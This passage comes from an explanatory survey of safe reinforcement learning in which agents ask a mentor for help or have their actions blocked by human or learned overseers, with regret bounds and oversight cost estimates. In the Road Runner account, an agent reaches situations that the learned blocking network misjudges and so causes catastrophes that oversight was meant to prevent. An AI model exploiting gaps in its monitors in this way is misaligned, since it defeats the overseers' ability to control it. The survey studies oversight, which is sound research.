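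and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. This total gap should go to zero for longer runs. That sounds impossible, since risk accumulates, but the agent can set its caution according to the planned length T. An agent that will run for a million steps asks about smaller differences between situations than one that will run for a thousand.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns from the mentor's answers alone, and to apply them to new inputs it relies on an assumption called local generalization. For any inputs x and x′,

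|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where π^m is the mentor's policy and d is the distance between inputs. If the mentor chose to brake on a 20-degree slope, braking on a 21-degree slope should be almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do there. The agent does not need to know L, which removes one of the worst difficulties of the certified-set methods. L still affects how quickly the regret shrinks, so nobody can calculate the actual risk without it.

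Even with this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee the agent's safety in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly does not. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next.

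In a run of a million steps with 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 97% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of about 8 in a million, but about 484,000 wrong guesses reduce the chance of survival to about 2%. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

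The agent can avoid this impossibility if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of a class's complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign every possible combination of two actions. The class "turn back if the slope exceeds some angle" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule turns back on a gentle slope and continues on a steeper one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are spread out, so that no small region receives far more than its share. If an adversary can choose every input, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. The slope class has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing angles inside the remaining range of uncertainty.

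The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks whenever the policy it is about to follow would take an action that the mentor has never chosen for a sufficiently similar input, which limits the harm any one mistake can do. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks go to zero as runs get longer.

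### When the agent also wants reward

The 2024 model covers only survival, which a rover might achieve by never moving. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions, given a single run and few questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They define regret by comparing the agent's reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and act independently. If the mentor reaches the good side of the ridge and the agent falls into the pit, regret includes the agent's loss at every later step, which Mentee's guarantee does not count.

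The proof divides the agent's loss into two parts: the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the loss from visiting worse states. If similar states have similar transition probabilities, an algorithm with small total regret in the survival model also keeps the agent's states close to those the mentor would have reached. The total loss of reward is then at most T + 1 times the regret for survival. The same algorithm, with the same settings, therefore works for both problems.

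For states described by n numbers, both the loss and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). This is always less than T, but for large n only barely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound gives these shares of steps with a question:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Increase in run length needed to halve that share |
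| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

The agent has to ask often because it learns only by asking, and the number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the space's dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

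Plaut and colleagues also describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of the environment. It does start without a safe seed or a safe policy, but it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and it can measure perfectly how similar two states are. The similarity measure has to reflect danger. In their example of spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally carry similar risks. If the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, the measure must treat the two spots as very different. Someone would have to know about the jump to build such a measure by hand, which is much the same difficulty as choosing L for terrain with a ledge.

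Kosoy's agent has finitely many states, so it needs no similarity measure, and it can learn to outperform its mentor. The later result covers infinitely many states and doesn't require calculations over a list of hypotheses, but it guarantees only that the agent does about as well as the mentor.

### Treating anything new as dangerous

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to general computable environments and addresses the harm an agent can do while pursuing reward, a danger that Mentee left open. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a large negative reward. After a long period of good rewards, the agent considers that penalty unlikely in familiar circumstances but cannot rule it out in new ones. It also has little to gain from new circumstances, because its rewards are already near the highest it considers possible.

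A mentor takes over whenever the agent predicts a value of −1 or below. For example, if the penalty is −1,000 at every step forever and the agent otherwise expects the full reward of 1, the mentor takes over as soon as the agent assigns the penalty a probability of about 0.2%. A mentor also takes over at random times, for periods that become longer but less frequent, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

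Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. They also prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. If no mentor has driven over the ridge, and "over the ridge" is simple enough to define, the agent will not be the first to go there.

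This covers many crude disasters but not harm that takes a long program to describe. It also gives no protection once a mentor has set a precedent. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and it becomes independent slowly. At a discount rate of 0.99, the theorem's schedule leaves the mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion, even if the safety trigger never operates.

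### What help costs

All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal error at each step, its chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.005%, and an agent with the same chance still satisfies the guarantees. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

A careless mentor can do even more damage to an agent that treats the mentor's choices as proof of safety. Suppose a mentor once crosses a slope where the rover has a 2% chance of rolling over, and the rover stays upright. This violates Kosoy's condition that the mentor never takes such an action, but the agent doesn't know that. It may conclude that the crossing is safe and use it every day until the rover rolls over.

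The help must also arrive in time, because the theorems assume that the agent has the answer before it acts. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes disasters that someone can prevent at the last moment from those that are inevitable by then. In the video game Pong, a player often makes the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before losing the point, and a mentor who takes over just before the loss cannot then prevent it. Timely help is also harder when the agent acts quickly. The model racing car in the SOOPER tests receives 60 commands a second, so a person who needs one second to react is 60 commands behind.

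Saunders and colleagues measured how much human time supervision takes. A person watched an agent play three slowed-down Atari games and blocked every action that would have caused a designated catastrophe. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on these decisions took over the blocking, and the agent continued to learn at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise, none occurred. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but not to zero, because the agent found situations that the network misjudged. Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Other agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent kept forgetting how bad these outcomes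 were and had to experience them again.

These results are favourable to human oversight because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. They estimated that the same method would take years of human time in other Atari games. Watching the entire training run is even less practical, since a person checking ten steps a second would need about 2,800 hours for 100 million steps.

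To block an action, a person has to recognise that it is dangerous, whereas a mentor only has to know something safe to do. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking where people can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent. They expect that in complex environments a mentor will often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it is dangerous.

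Human time remains a bottleneck in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that when a person can take over from a learning robot, that person generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. Its method gives the decision and the correction to a second learned agent and keeps the person as a backstop. This saves labour, but the second agent also has to learn what is dangerous, and that can go wrong, as it did with the network in Road Runner.

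Rationing questions is also difficult. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that pay for advice from a language model. The agent asks only if the estimated benefit, minus a margin for error, is at least the price. If the margins are right, every question is worth its price when the agent asks it. But a one-step rule like this can still be arbitrarily far from the best plan, because asking now may use up a question that would be worth more later. For example, a rover with one question left might use it to ask about a shortcut that saves ten minutes, and then have none left when it reaches a dangerous ledge.
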